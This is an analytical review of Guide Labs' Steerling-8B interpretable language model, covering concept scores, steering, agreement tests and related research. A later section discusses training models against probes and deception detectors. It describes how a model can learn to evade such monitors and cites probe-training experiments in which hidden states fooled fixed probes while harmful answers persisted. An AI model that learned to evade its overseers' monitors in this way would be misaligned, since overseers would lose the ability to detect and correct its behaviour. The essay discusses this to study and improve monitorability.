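Guide Labs used the model's representations to compute a coherence score for every named and discovered concept. Named concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model also rated the concepts from 0 to 10 for crispness and usefulness. The two groups received similar ratings, with crispness around 7 or 8 for both. Guide Labs cautiously concludes that the discovered concepts are less coherent by the computed score but "maybe similarly crisp".

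I would trust the calculated score more because the language model saw the labels along with the tokens, and a label like "Negation Meets Commerce" can make a mixed list look deliberate.

For contrast, Guide Labs printed the favoured tokens of six random directions in three other language models, and these lists make no sense. The comparison supports the claim that Steerling-8B's discovered concepts are more orderly than arbitrary directions. But few researchers would try to interpret arbitrary directions, so a harder test would compare the discovered concepts with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an ordinary model of the same size.

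The names are good enough to suggest what a discovered concept might represent, but anyone relying on a name in an explanation should first check the concept's activations. Guide Labs has not published such a check for the 101,196 discovered concepts as a group.

### Whether the measures improve with scale

Guide Labs claims that its models become more interpretable as they become more capable. To test this, the company computed the four measures for the left-to-right and diffusion models from its scaling experiments. It then fitted a curve to each measure:

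m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

*C* is the computation used in training, and *e* is the limit the measure approaches as *C* grows. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise. All four measures improved with computation in both families. The table gives the fits for diffusion models and the values these fits predict for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | R² | Fitted limit (90% interval) | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual |
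|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.65 | 0 (0 to 0.002) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 0.73 | 0 (0 to 3.69) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.52 | 1 (0.86 to 1) | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Name alignment | 0.64 | 3.92 (3.79 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

R² is the share of the variation between models that the curve accounts for. It ranges from 0.50 to 0.73 across both families, so the curve leaves a quarter to a half of the variation unexplained. These fits support a trend within the range of the experiments, but Steerling-8B is outside that range because it used about 250 times as much computation as the largest run.

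The limits are even less certain. Three of the four in the table equal the best value the measure allows. Guide Labs attributes this to data that do not yet curve enough to show where improvement will stop, and advises reading these limits as bounds on the true plateau, not as precise predictions. For name alignment, the fitted limit is 5 for left-to-right models but 3.92 for diffusion models. If the second figure is right, more computation would improve Steerling-8B's name alignment by at most 0.15.

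The predictions look accurate partly because the measures have narrow ranges. Guide Labs emphasises that the prediction for the concept loss was within 0.0004, but the small models' losses were all between roughly 0.002 and 0.003, so an error of that size would be a large part of the differences between them. For concept contribution, the fitted curve gives about 0.82 at the largest budget in the experiments and 0.919 for Steerling-8B. The actual value was 0.876, so the gain was only about half of what was predicted, and the remainder's share was 12.4% instead of 8.1%. Most of Steerling-8B's training used less dropout on the remainder than the small models did, which may account for some of the shortfall.

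Independence was better than predicted, though a longer hidden state can lower that loss by itself.

Small models may also do badly for reasons other than capability. The smallest had to represent all 33,732 named concepts with hidden states of only 320 numbers. Runs with more computation also generally used more labelled text, which matters most for rare concepts. The fits use computation as their only variable, so they can't separate these effects. It would help to train several model sizes on the same number of labelled chunks, and then vary the number of chunks for one size.

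The trend for concept loss depends entirely on the final fifth of each run, when the learning rate falls to zero and the model switches from true labels to its own concept predictions. Computation accounted for only 1% of the variation in the diffusion models' concept loss before that phase and 65% after it. The trend for name alignment was nearly the same before and after, which makes it the most convincing of the four trends.

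But even name alignment did not keep improving during Steerling-8B's pretraining. It peaked near 4 in the first third of the run, then fell to 3.73. Concept loss fell early and then slowly climbed, and independence loss rose sharply near the end. Only concept contribution was clearly better at the end than halfway through. The last training stage raised name alignment slightly, to 3.77, which is still below its early peak. More computation therefore does not reliably improve these measures, and the training schedule seems to matter at least as much.

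In the earlier article, Ismail and colleagues reached a more modest conclusion. They compared three model sizes in each family and found that concept detection (measured by AUC) and token control stayed flat as models grew, while independence improved. They presented this as good news because larger models have more capacity to work around a bottleneck but had not done so.

A flat AUC is compatible with a falling concept loss because AUC depends only on how the model ranks passages, while the loss also depends on how well its probabilities match the labels' frequencies. A larger model could match those frequencies better without getting better at telling which passages are about investing. The two sets of experiments also differed in design and in the range of models they covered. Together, they are reasonable evidence that these measures do not get worse as models grow to moderate size,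 provided training goes well. The evidence that scale itself makes models easier to understand is weaker, because it comes from noisy fits to measures that can improve for other reasons.

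## Testing explanations by changing concepts

The four measures describe the model as it runs normally. An explanation also implies how the output would change if someone changed the model. If "investing" contributes 1.8 to a logit, removing "investing" should lower the logit by 1.8.

In its technical report, Guide Labs calls this property agreement. To test it, a researcher works out from the explanation how much an edit should change a logit, then runs the edited model and measures the actual change. The explanation passes if

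|Δℓ(observed) − Δℓ(predicted)| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance. If the predicted change is −1.8 and the observed change is −1.5, the gap is 0.3, which passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1.

Guide Labs requires validity as well as agreement, meaning that training must have covered the kind of state the edit creates. A concept's activation must therefore stay within the range seen in ordinary text or among values sampled in training. Outside that range, the result may only show how the network reacts to strange input.

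### An edit that the remainder can undo

For the earlier example with a logit of 4, the table shows what happens when someone sets the activation of "investing" to zero.

| Part | Before the edit | After, with the old remainder | After, with a new remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Logit | 4 | 2.2 | 4 |

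If the software keeps the old remainder, the logit falls by 1.8, as predicted. If it recomputes the remainder, the remainder grows by the amount "investing" lost and the logit stays at 4. The prediction is then off by 1.8, the entire contribution of "investing".

The effect of an edit therefore depends on when it is made. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an outside description of Steerling-8B's computation, lists the steps: combine the concept embeddings, subtract the concept information from the hidden state to get the remainder, then add the concept information back. An edit made before the subtraction cancels out, but one made between the subtraction and the final addition remains in the result.

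When Guide Labs released the model, it argued that editing concepts changes what the model does because over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. That doesn't follow. An edit would have no effect if the remainder were recomputed afterward, even if the concepts contributed 99%.

Guide Labs also states that an additive bottleneck gives exact agreement, with ξ = 0. This is correct if the old remainder stays in place, but then the agreement follows from arithmetic and would hold even for a model with random embeddings. With the reversed embedding from the same example, the explanation would predict that removing "investing" raises the logit by 1.8, and the logit would rise from 4 to 5.8.

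A more informative test checks a prediction that the arithmetic doesn't guarantee, such as a change in the text. Whether the text changes also depends on the logits of the other tokens. In the example from the beginning, "diversify" had a logit of 5, "wait" had 3, and "investing" supplied 2.6 of the 5. If "investing" also supplied 1 of the 3, removing it leaves logits of 2.4 and 2, and the probability of "diversify" falls from 88% to about 60%.

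The formula also covers only one pass through the network. Once the model picks a different token, that token becomes part of the context for later tokens, and the original contributions no longer predict the result. Guide Labs' four measures don't compare predicted changes with observed ones, and neither does its steering benchmark, which rates the finished text.

### How steering works in Steerling-8B

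Guide Labs' method steers a model by adding a concept's embedding to the hidden states, rather than by setting an activation. The software rescales the embedding to length 1, multiplies it by a strength γ and adds the result at masked positions in every layer from a chosen one onwards, so the change builds up before it reaches the output.

The same strength would affect some concepts far more than others, so the software calibrates γ for each concept:

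γ = τ / (largest value of e · W(y) over all tokens y)

Here *e* is the rescaled embedding, *W*(y) is the output head's row for token *y*, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. If τ is 10, a concept such as "investing" whose largest increase in any token's logit is 0.5 per unit gets a γ of 20, and a concept whose largest increase is 2 gets a γ of 5. This calculation assumes a single addition just before the output head. The software adds the embedding in many layers, and the layers in between transform it, so the largest shift in a logit may be quite different from 10.

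This edit differs from the one the additive formula describes because the addition happens before the concept module. The module receives the altered hidden state and computes new activations and a new remainder, which again add up to that state. The output therefore depends on the altered state whether or not the activation of "investing" rises. Someone could copy the embedding, delete the concept module and steer the rest of the network to the same text.

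Successful steering thus shows that the network responds suitably to the embedding as a direction. This is useful evidence, since an embedding for "investing" that made the model write about football would be wrong. But it is only indirect evidence for the attribution, which multiplies the embedding by an activation on unedited text.

Guide Labs says steering is impossible in other existing models, yet it also calls adding directions to hidden states a well-established technique and cites several examples. Steerling-8B differs in where the direction comes from. It is one of the model's own parameters and was named before training, whereas in an ordinary model researchers estimate it from examples or take it from a dictionary of features fitted after training.

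To suppress a concept, the software adds the embedding with a negative strength and also edits the logits directly:

new logit(v) = logit(v) − s × max(0, e · W(v))

With the maximum, subtracting a concept lowers the logits of tokens the concept promotes and leaves other logits unchanged. Without it, subtracting a concept about publishing lowers the logits of "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin", but also raises those of unrelated tokens that the concept suppresses, such as "problem" and "breakpoint". These unrelated tokens can then dominate the generated text.

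The gate makes sense for producing readable text, but it makes the edit match the explanation less closely. Suppose the concept "publishing" has an activation of 0.9, and its fixed factors are 2 for "ISBN" and −1 for "breakpoint". According to the additive formula, removing the concept lowers "ISBN" by 1.8 and raises "breakpoint" by 0.9. The gate blocks the increase. It also subtracts the same amount at positions where the activation is zero and the formula predicts no change.

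Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, describes a form of suppression that is much closer to the formula. It removes one concept's contribution at the layer of concept activations, before it can affect the output. Nguyen illustrates this with a single prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit, where the aim is to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law. This is the right kind of edit for an agreement test, but Nguyen's systematic evaluation covers adding concepts, not removing them.

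### Steering scores

For the main evaluation, Guide Labs sampled 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. A language model judge, again Mistral-Small-3.1, rated how strongly each text expressed the concept, from 0 to 2, and separately how fluent and coherent it was, also from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either of them is low:

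combined = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

As a comparison, Guide Labs put the concept's name and description in front of the prompt and left the network alone.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
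| Final model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse, so prompting had the higher combined score. Guide Labs calls the drop in quality substantial, but steering lowered quality by only 0.136 compared with unsteered text. Most of the quality gap between steered and prompted text existed before any steering, perhaps because the fixed prompt gave the model little to write about. About a third of the concepts never activated at any steering strength.

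The last training stage raised the steering score to 1.148, almost level with prompting, but the prompting score comes from the earlier checkpoint. Guide Labs gives no prompting score for the final model, which may follow prompts better, since it does better on every capability benchmark the company ran before and after this stage. The company also doesn't say what share of concepts still fails to activate.

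Several things changed in that stage, so the two 10-billion-token runs that Guide Labs used to check for side effects give better evidence about the steering phases themselves:

| Run | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| With steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |

Even the run without steering phases improved on the pretrained model's score of 1.020, so ordinary training on the new data accounts for part of the improvement. The steering phases mostly improved the quality of the text and barely changed how strongly it expressed the concept. The short run with steering phases outscored the final model. The final model had far more ordinary training after its steering phases, which may have weakened their effect, but it was also trained on different text.

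These runs may not have been well matched. Guide Labs describes the control as the run on its math-heavy mixture, but the control's benchmark scores differ from those the company reports elsewhere for that mixture and are identical to those of a run that combined real and synthetic web text. If the run with steering phases used only real text, the two runs differed in their training data as well as in steering.

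Small differences between the scores mean little. If the ratings for individual concepts have a standard deviation of 0.6, an average over 72 concepts has a standard error of about 0.07, which is far larger than the difference between 1.148 and 1.156.

The combined score can also look good when every text fails on one of the two scales. Suppose half of the texts score 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half score 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so the combined score is 1. Computing the harmonic mean for each text before averaging would give 0. By this stricter method, steering scored 0.843 after pretraining and 0.963 in the final model. Guide Labs doesn't report the stricter score for prompting.

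The later scores are weaker evidence for the attribution than the early ones, because the respond and express losses train the model to react to an added embedding.

In an earlier test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, Nguyen reported a concept score of 0.783 and a quality score of 1.371, for a combined score of 0.997. Unsteered text had a quality score of 1.633 in that test and 1.108 in the later one, so the prompts matter a lot. Nguyen didn't compare steering with prompting.

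### Other trials of Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tests concept edits on harmful requests about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, sampled from WildGuard, a public safety dataset. The unedited base model gave harmful responses to 80% of them. Concept edits reduced the rate to 29%, which was lower than for a LLaMA 8B model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

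Guide Labs made two kinds of edits. The first suppressed concepts that were active while the model wrote a harmful response. The second imposed the activation pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that" on the harmful prompt. This second kind can produce a refusal even if every concept has the wrong name, so it provides little evidence about whether the explanations are correct. The 29% covers both kinds, and Guide Labs doesn't report how often the model also refused harmless requests after the edits. A better test of the names would be to suppress only the concepts listed in the explanation as causes of the harmful response, then suppress an equally large set of unrelated concepts and compare the results.

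I know of only one hands-on trial from outside the company, and it is small. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) ran the released model on a desktop machine with the prompt "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is". Without steering, the model wrote about location, transport and schools. With the concept for tenancy law at a weight of 2, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At −1, it went back to types of property and location. Weights of 3 or more produced repeated tokens, and Morishige considered 1 to 1.5 the practical range.

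This confirms that the controls work outside Guide Labs, at least for one concept that suits the prompt well. It doesn't test agreement, because Morishige didn't first use the concept's contribution to predict what changing the concept would do.

Morishige also measured the named concepts' share of the contribution, which Guide Labs doesn't publish separately. For the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", it was between 7% and 18% at each token, and discovered concepts made up the majority. This was a single sentence with all its tokens visible, whereas the model normally predicts masked tokens. But if these figures are at all typical, removing one named concept should rarely change what the model writes. An agreement test would then need to measure small changes in logits or edit many concepts together.

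### Proteins, where a program can check the result

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) tests interventions without a judge, because a program can compute some properties of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can calculate exactly how much a paragraph is about investing.

These protein models work like masked language models for text, with amino acids as tokens. The largest has 3 billion parameters, and all of them use 718 concepts, including molecular weight, electric charge and hydropathy, a measure of how strongly a protein repels water. The linear output layer receives the concept embeddings side by side with a separate representation for everything else. That representation isn't computed by subtracting the concepts, so it doesn't automatically cancel an edit to a concept.

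The main experiment used 14 properties. The researchers tested increases in a property on 10,000 sequences with low values and decreases on 10,000 with high values. They masked 5% of each sequence, changed the concept's value, had the model fill in the masked positions and computed the property of the new protein. For example, replacing glutamic acid, which is negatively charged, with positively charged lysine raises the protein's charge.

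The property moved in the intended direction nearly every time, where chance would give about 50%. The bottleneck model beat models that received the desired properties as extra input by at least 15 percentage points, and it changed the properties about three times as much. When the researchers edited hydropathy and charge one after the other, both moved in the intended direction in 94% of cases. The next-best model scored 34 percentage points lower, and chance would give about 25%.

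Part of this advantage over the simplest competing model may come from which amino acids were masked. Ismail and colleagues masked those that most affected the property, while the simplest competitor used random masking. Masking the most influential amino acids made control about twice as effective as masking at random. The other competitor also masked positions based on their effect, so the bottleneck itself probably helped too.

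The researchers also deliberately trained a faulty model by scaling the values for aromaticity (the share of amino acids with a certain ring structure) so badly that the model could hardly learn the concept. The output layer's weights from aromaticity to every amino acid were close to zero, so the researchers predicted, before intervening, that changing the concept would have no effect. The experiment confirmed this.

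This is closer to an agreement test than anything Guide Labs has published for Steerling-8B, because the weights came before the intervention. It is also about the easiest possible case, with one broken concept and a predicted effect of zero. A harder test would be to predict the size of the change for all 14 properties and compare the predictions with the computed values.

In the properly trained model, the weights also match known chemistry. For the charge concept, acidic amino acids have negative weights and basic ones have positive weights. But charge suits a linear output layer unusually well, because a protein's charge is roughly the sum of its amino acids' charges. A concept like "this text is about investing" is not a sum over the text's words in the same way.

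### Satisfying the classifier without changing the text

A concept can register as strongly present inside a model but be absent from its output. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied this in models that write restaurant reviews with four chosen attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense.

During training, an encoder turns each review into a code of 128 numbers, 32 for each attribute. Simple classifiers learn to predict the attributes from the code, and another network uses the code to adjust every layer of the text generator. When generating a new review, there is no text to encode. An obvious way to get a code is to start with a rough one and optimise it until the classifiers predict the desired attributes.

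The optimisation succeeded, but the generated text didn't reliably have the intended attributes. On attribute combinations that had occurred in training, separate classifiers found the intended attributes in 41.5% to 46.9% of cases, depending on the underlying language model. Guessing gives 42.5%, the average of 50% for each of three two-way attributes and 20% for the five cuisines. Some outputs repeated a few words in a loop, and others were ordinary prose about unrelated subjects.

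The same trained models worked much better with a different code. Bing and Shao fitted a small network to predict the average code of real reviews with a given combination of attributes. With these average codes, accuracy was 55% to 76%. Those figures are for a combination that had not occurred in training, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones for optimised codes. A second data split, with half of the 40 combinations held out, allows a comparison on the same unseen combinations:

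| Language model | Optimised code | Average code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 52.8% | 60.5% |

Here the average codes still do better with every model, but their advantage is 7 to 19 points, smaller than the headline figures suggest. The optimised codes do somewhat better than 42.5%.

Bing and Shao attribute this to optimisation pushing the code away from the codes of real reviews, which are the only ones the generator was trained on. A classifier's confidence keeps growing as the code moves further in the right direction. With a single number and a sigmoid, a value of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a value of 10 gives 0.99995, so the optimiser can still increase confidence by raising the value, even if real reviews never have values above 2.

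They tested this explanation in three ways. First, they measured how far the codes were from the centre of the training data, scaled so that codes of real reviews had an average distance of 1. The optimised codes were at 3.3 to 3.7 and the average codes at 0.5 to 0.6. Second, they found that the optimised codes changed the hidden states inside the LLaMA model about 40 times as much as real codes did. The third and most convincing test added a penalty to the optimisation for distance from the centre, which raised accuracy from about 42–44% to 57% for GPT-2 and 53% for LLaMA. Penalising only values more than two standard deviations from the centre also helped, so the gain didn't depend on pulling every code towards the centre.

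Distance can't fully explain the gap, because even the best penalised codes were 7 to 29 points behind the average codes. The average codes also have the advantage of leaving out the quirks of individual reviews. In one model, codes varied more among reviews with the same attributes than the average codes did between combinations of attributes.

Bing and Shao also found that the choice of evaluator can determine whether steering appears to work. In a test on positive and negative reviews with LLaMA 3 8B, text from optimised codes scored 50%, which is chance, under one sentiment classifier. It scored 92% under the classifier that Sun and colleagues had used for their own steering tests, although its perplexity was 432, compared with 17 for text from the code of a real review. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to that classifier's tendency to label broken text as positive. This can't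 fully explain the score, because the classifier also labelled 83% of the intended negative texts as negative. More likely, the texts were barely readable but still contained words that indicated the sentiment.

Steerling-8B's steering adds a learned embedding instead of an optimised code, so these results don't directly apply to it, but the symptoms are similar. Morishige's output turned into repeated tokens at high weights, and Guide Labs attributes the poor steering of the pretrained model to edits that were absent from its training. Guide Labs calibrates the steering strength by its expected effect on the logits, without checking whether the hidden states stay within their usual range. Researchers could use the released weights to measure how far steering moves those states and whether the text gets worse as the distance grows.

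## Whether the explanation describes the model's computation

A steered model can write exactly the text someone wanted even if the explanation of its unsteered text was wrong. In its technical report, Guide Labs sets a stricter standard. The company calls a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Part of the training recipe that should secure it |
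|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The concept module |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how an edit changes a logit, within a tolerance ξ | The concept module |
| Validity | Training covered the kind of state that the edit creates | The mask marker, a trained stand-in for a missing word |
| Interpretation | Each description fits what its variable represents | Concept labels and the losses that use them |
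| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | The losses that limit the remainder |

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect inside the model, while interpretation and coverage concern how useful the explanation is to a reader. This distinction helps with cases like the "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, where the figure for the concept's effect on a logit can be right even though its name is incomplete.

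These conditions improve on the usual informal definition, which is only that an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, because each one is testable. They apply to a training procedure, so a single model can't meet them on its own, and a second run from a different random start would also have to pass.

### Whether the concepts take part in the computation

Nativeness is the hardest condition to judge because "take part" has two meanings. In the weak sense, a variable takes part if the software uses it to compute the output, and Steerling-8B's concepts clearly do. In the stronger sense, a variable takes part only if changing it would change the output. Without steering, Steerling-8B's concepts don't take part in this sense, because the remainder makes up for any change in them, so the output head still receives the original hidden state.

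The module also detects named concepts the way a linear probe does, by multiplying the hidden state by a stored list of numbers and applying a sigmoid. Guide Labs objects that probes detect information without showing that the model uses it. The same objection applies to a detector whose effect the remainder cancels. Someone could attach such a module to a finished LLaMA model by freezing the network, fitting detectors and embeddings, and defining the remainder by subtraction, and the contributions would still add up exactly.

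The best reply is that training shaped Steerling-8B's network through the module. The concept loss trained the body of the network to produce hidden states that make the named concepts easy to detect. Dropout removed some of the remainder, and teacher forcing sometimes replaced activations with labels, so the output head could not always rely on the full hidden state and had to work with concept sums. The finished network may therefore depend on the concepts' directions, even though the module now only reads them out. Removing the remainder has little effect on several benchmarks, which supports this.

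Building the concepts into training makes it likely that the hidden states are organised around them in general, which is an advantage over a probe fitted afterwards, but it doesn't show that the model used "investing" to choose a particular word. To test how much the advantage matters, Guide Labs could train a second model of about 1.5 billion parameters without concept losses, freeze it, fit the same kind of module to it, and then remove the remainder from both models. If the module fitted afterwards did equally well, building the concepts into training would have gained little.

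Guide Labs could also meet the stronger version of the condition simply by offering a mode that runs without the remainder, if removing it harms the model as little as the company reports. Every logit would then depend on the concept activations, although most of the dependence might be on discovered concepts.

### The other four conditions

If the software keeps the old remainder after an edit, the predicted and observed changes must agree by arithmetic. Guide Labs has not published a test that compares the two in a case where they could differ.

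Masking a word in the prompt gives good evidence about Steerling-8B's computation. The model processed masked tokens throughout training, so a prompt with one masked word is an ordinary input. Left-to-right models usually have no mask token, and replacing a word with zeros in one of them may mainly show how the model handles strange input.

The evidence is mixed for edits to concepts. Teacher forcing exposed the output head to sums over named concepts with activations of exactly 0 and 1, and the steering phases added concept embeddings to the hidden states. But the respond and express losses train the model to react only when a concept is strengthened. They don't cover the methods Guide Labs uses to suppress a concept, which are negative strengths and direct subtraction from the logits.

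In the human study that Guide Labs presents as evidence for interpretation, people judged words from passages that Atlas had labelled, so the results don't depend on Steerling-8B. The evidence about the model itself is the language model judge's average rating of 3.77 out of 5. That rating concerns the words a concept favours, not the passages where it is active, and an average can't establish a condition that must hold for each of 33,732 concepts.

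The definition does not set a value for ζ, so coverage has no clear threshold. Even meaningless concepts can score well on concept contribution, so the reported score of 0.876 does not by itself show good coverage. The condition also requires the explanation to report the remainder. In the worked example about putting all one's savings into one stock, the technical report lists five concepts and their contributions but not the remainder.

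### What the list of concepts leaves out

Even if Steerling-8B met all five conditions, its concept explanations would cover only the last linear step. Suppose the model reads "She retired to the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and her pension arrives in" and continues with "euros". The explanation might attribute 2.1 of the logit to "currencies", 0.8 to "France" and 0.5 to "pensions".

Every entry makes sense, but the list doesn't show how the model got from the tower to the currency. It may have identified the tower's country as France and then retrieved France's currency. Or it may have learned that "Eiffel Tower" and "euros" often appear in the same travel guides. Both routes could produce the same hidden state and therefore the same list. For a landmark that travel guides rarely mention, only the first route would give the right currency.

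The entry for "France" shows that the final hidden state contains information about France and that the concept's embedding favours "euros". It doesn't show whether the model used that information to predict "euros". The model might represent France at that point only because the information is likely to help it predict the next sentence.

To tell the routes apart, a researcher could replace the numbers that represent France in the network's middle layers with those for Japan. The model should then write "yen" if it identifies the country first, and "euros" if it relies on the travel guides. Steerling-8B's steering is a poor substitute for this test. It can add the embedding of "Japan" in earlier layers, but the embedding also reaches the output head, where it may directly make "yen" more likely, so the model could write "yen" whichever route it normally takes.

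### Tracing a concept back to the prompt

Input attribution connects the output to words in the prompt, but the version in Guide Labs' technical report does not fill this gap because it bypasses the concepts. It uses Integrated Gradients to score each prompt token's influence on the output logit. A reader sees a list of influential words and a list of influential concepts, with nothing to connect "savings" in one to "investing" in the other. The company's earlier article traces concept activations back to the prompt, which is more useful for this purpose.

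Guide Labs itself criticises gradient methods because a gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing. Integrated Gradients largely answers this criticism. If only one token moves from the mask to its actual value, the score approaches

score = logit(with the word) − logit(with the mask)

as the number of steps grows. If the logit is 5 with "savings" in the prompt and 3.8 with a mask in its place, the score is 1.2. Running the model twice would give the same number without any gradients.

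If all the prompt's tokens move together, the scores instead add up to the total change from a fully masked prompt. How that total is divided among the tokens then depends on the states in between, such as a blend of 40% "savings" and 60% mask. In training, a token is either masked or visible, so the model was trained only on the two ends of the path, although Guide Labs describes the path as consisting of states the model was trained on.

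Masking one word at a time can miss words that the activation depends on. If a prompt contains both "stock" and "shares", and either word is enough to activate "investing", masking only one of them doesn't change the activation. Both words then get a score of zero, even though the activation depends on having at least one of them.

A concept detector may not use the right part of the input. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on photographs of birds using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a result. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg.

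A plausible explanation is that every training photograph of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels. A network can therefore recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the leg colour from the species, usually correctly, without using the leg.

Margeloiu and colleagues also compared which concepts mattered in predicting the species with those that mattered to a predictor trained on true concept values. The saliency maps of a sequentially trained model matched that predictor's with an R² of 0.47, and those of a jointly trained model with an R² of 0.24. Both models used the concepts differently from that predictor.

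This evidence is limited because the saliency maps are individual examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) later reported a more encouraging result. Models trained on concept labels identified playing cards in pictures with over 99.9% accuracy, and the input features supporting each concept were on the expected card.

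"Investing" is probably more like leg colour than like a playing card, because Atlas labels whole chunks of text and related topics tend to occur together. Steerling-8B could therefore learn to infer "investing" from a mention of retirement and a formal tone. To check this, people could mark the words that make each of a set of passages about investing. If masking those words lowers the activation much more than masking the same number of other words, the detector is using the right evidence.

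### Training on the explanation

A post on the forum LessWrong about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B argued more broadly that aligning activations with labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post called this a clear example of "the most forbidden technique", a name Zvi Mowshowitz coined in 2025 for training a model against the tools that people use to inspect it.

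For example, if training penalises a model whenever a deception detector gives a high score, the model can lower the penalty either by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the detector misses. *Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* compares this to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviour that the tools catch, further training produces new bad behaviour, and over many rounds the kinds that escape detection accumulate.

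Experiments show that evasion does happen, but that it depends on the method. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that comply with harmful requests. Probes scored the models' hidden states as they answered, with scores above zero for harmful content, and the training loss was

L(probe) = average of max(0, 1 + score)

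The loss is zero only when each score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary requests.

With fixed probes, the hidden states soon moved to the harmless side, but the answers remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as before, so the training had not hidden the information.

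The improved models rarely refused, however, and often misread the request instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer was harmless, but misunderstanding the user was not the intended improvement.

In one of two probe methods compared in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), the probe only ranked the answers of a model with 1 billion parameters, and the model was trained to prefer the less toxic ones. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes could still detect toxicity with an AUC of 0.93. When an ordinary text classifier ranked the answers instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but new probes reached an AUC of only 0.77.

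In the other version, the loss included the score of a fixed probe while the model learned from toxic comments. This is closer to a concept loss because training can change the hidden states directly to get a better score. It helped little, as toxic replies still rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe. The probes used in training also became slightly less accurate. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so a difference of three points is three replies.

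Steerling-8B's concept detectors change along with the rest of the network, as in the more successful version of the harmfulness experiment. The training pressure also differs, because the concept loss trains activations to match labels on existing text, and concealing a behaviour would not lower that loss. The comparison to the most forbidden technique would apply if developers later trained the model to keep a concept like "deception" low. Some of the 126 concepts from fixed lists concern alignment, so developers could be tempted to do this.

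The post also claims that concepts can match their labels without affecting the output. This is correct, because the concept loss doesn't depend on the embeddings. A low concept loss therefore isn't evidence that the concepts affect the output.

Other writers defend training on a model's internals. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward factually correct claims, partly because checking such claims with another language model is expensive. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* argues that blanket objections to such training are overblown. It says the real danger is training on every reliable method for checking the model, because developers would then have none left.

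By that standard, Guide Labs' four interpretability measures are not enough, because Steerling-8B's training targeted all of them, directly or indirectly. The company needs checks that played no part in training, such as passages labelled by people or a comparison of the predicted and observed effects of edits.

*Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* suggests running evaluations on a version of the model from before it was trained on interpretability tools. Steerling-8B has no such version because its training included the concept losses from the start. The nearest substitute would be an ordinary model trained on the same text.

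### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Guide Labs argues against explaining models after training, citing recent results on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild hidden states from a learned dictionary of directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true directions were known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, built from about 20 of 3,200 possible directions.

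When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the best design found 43%. Good reconstruction was therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder had found the true directions.

They then trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting half of the autoencoder to random values. In one variant, the dictionary's directions stayed random. In another, the part that decides when each direction is active stayed random. In a third, the directions could change, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on four standard tests:

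| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, rated automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

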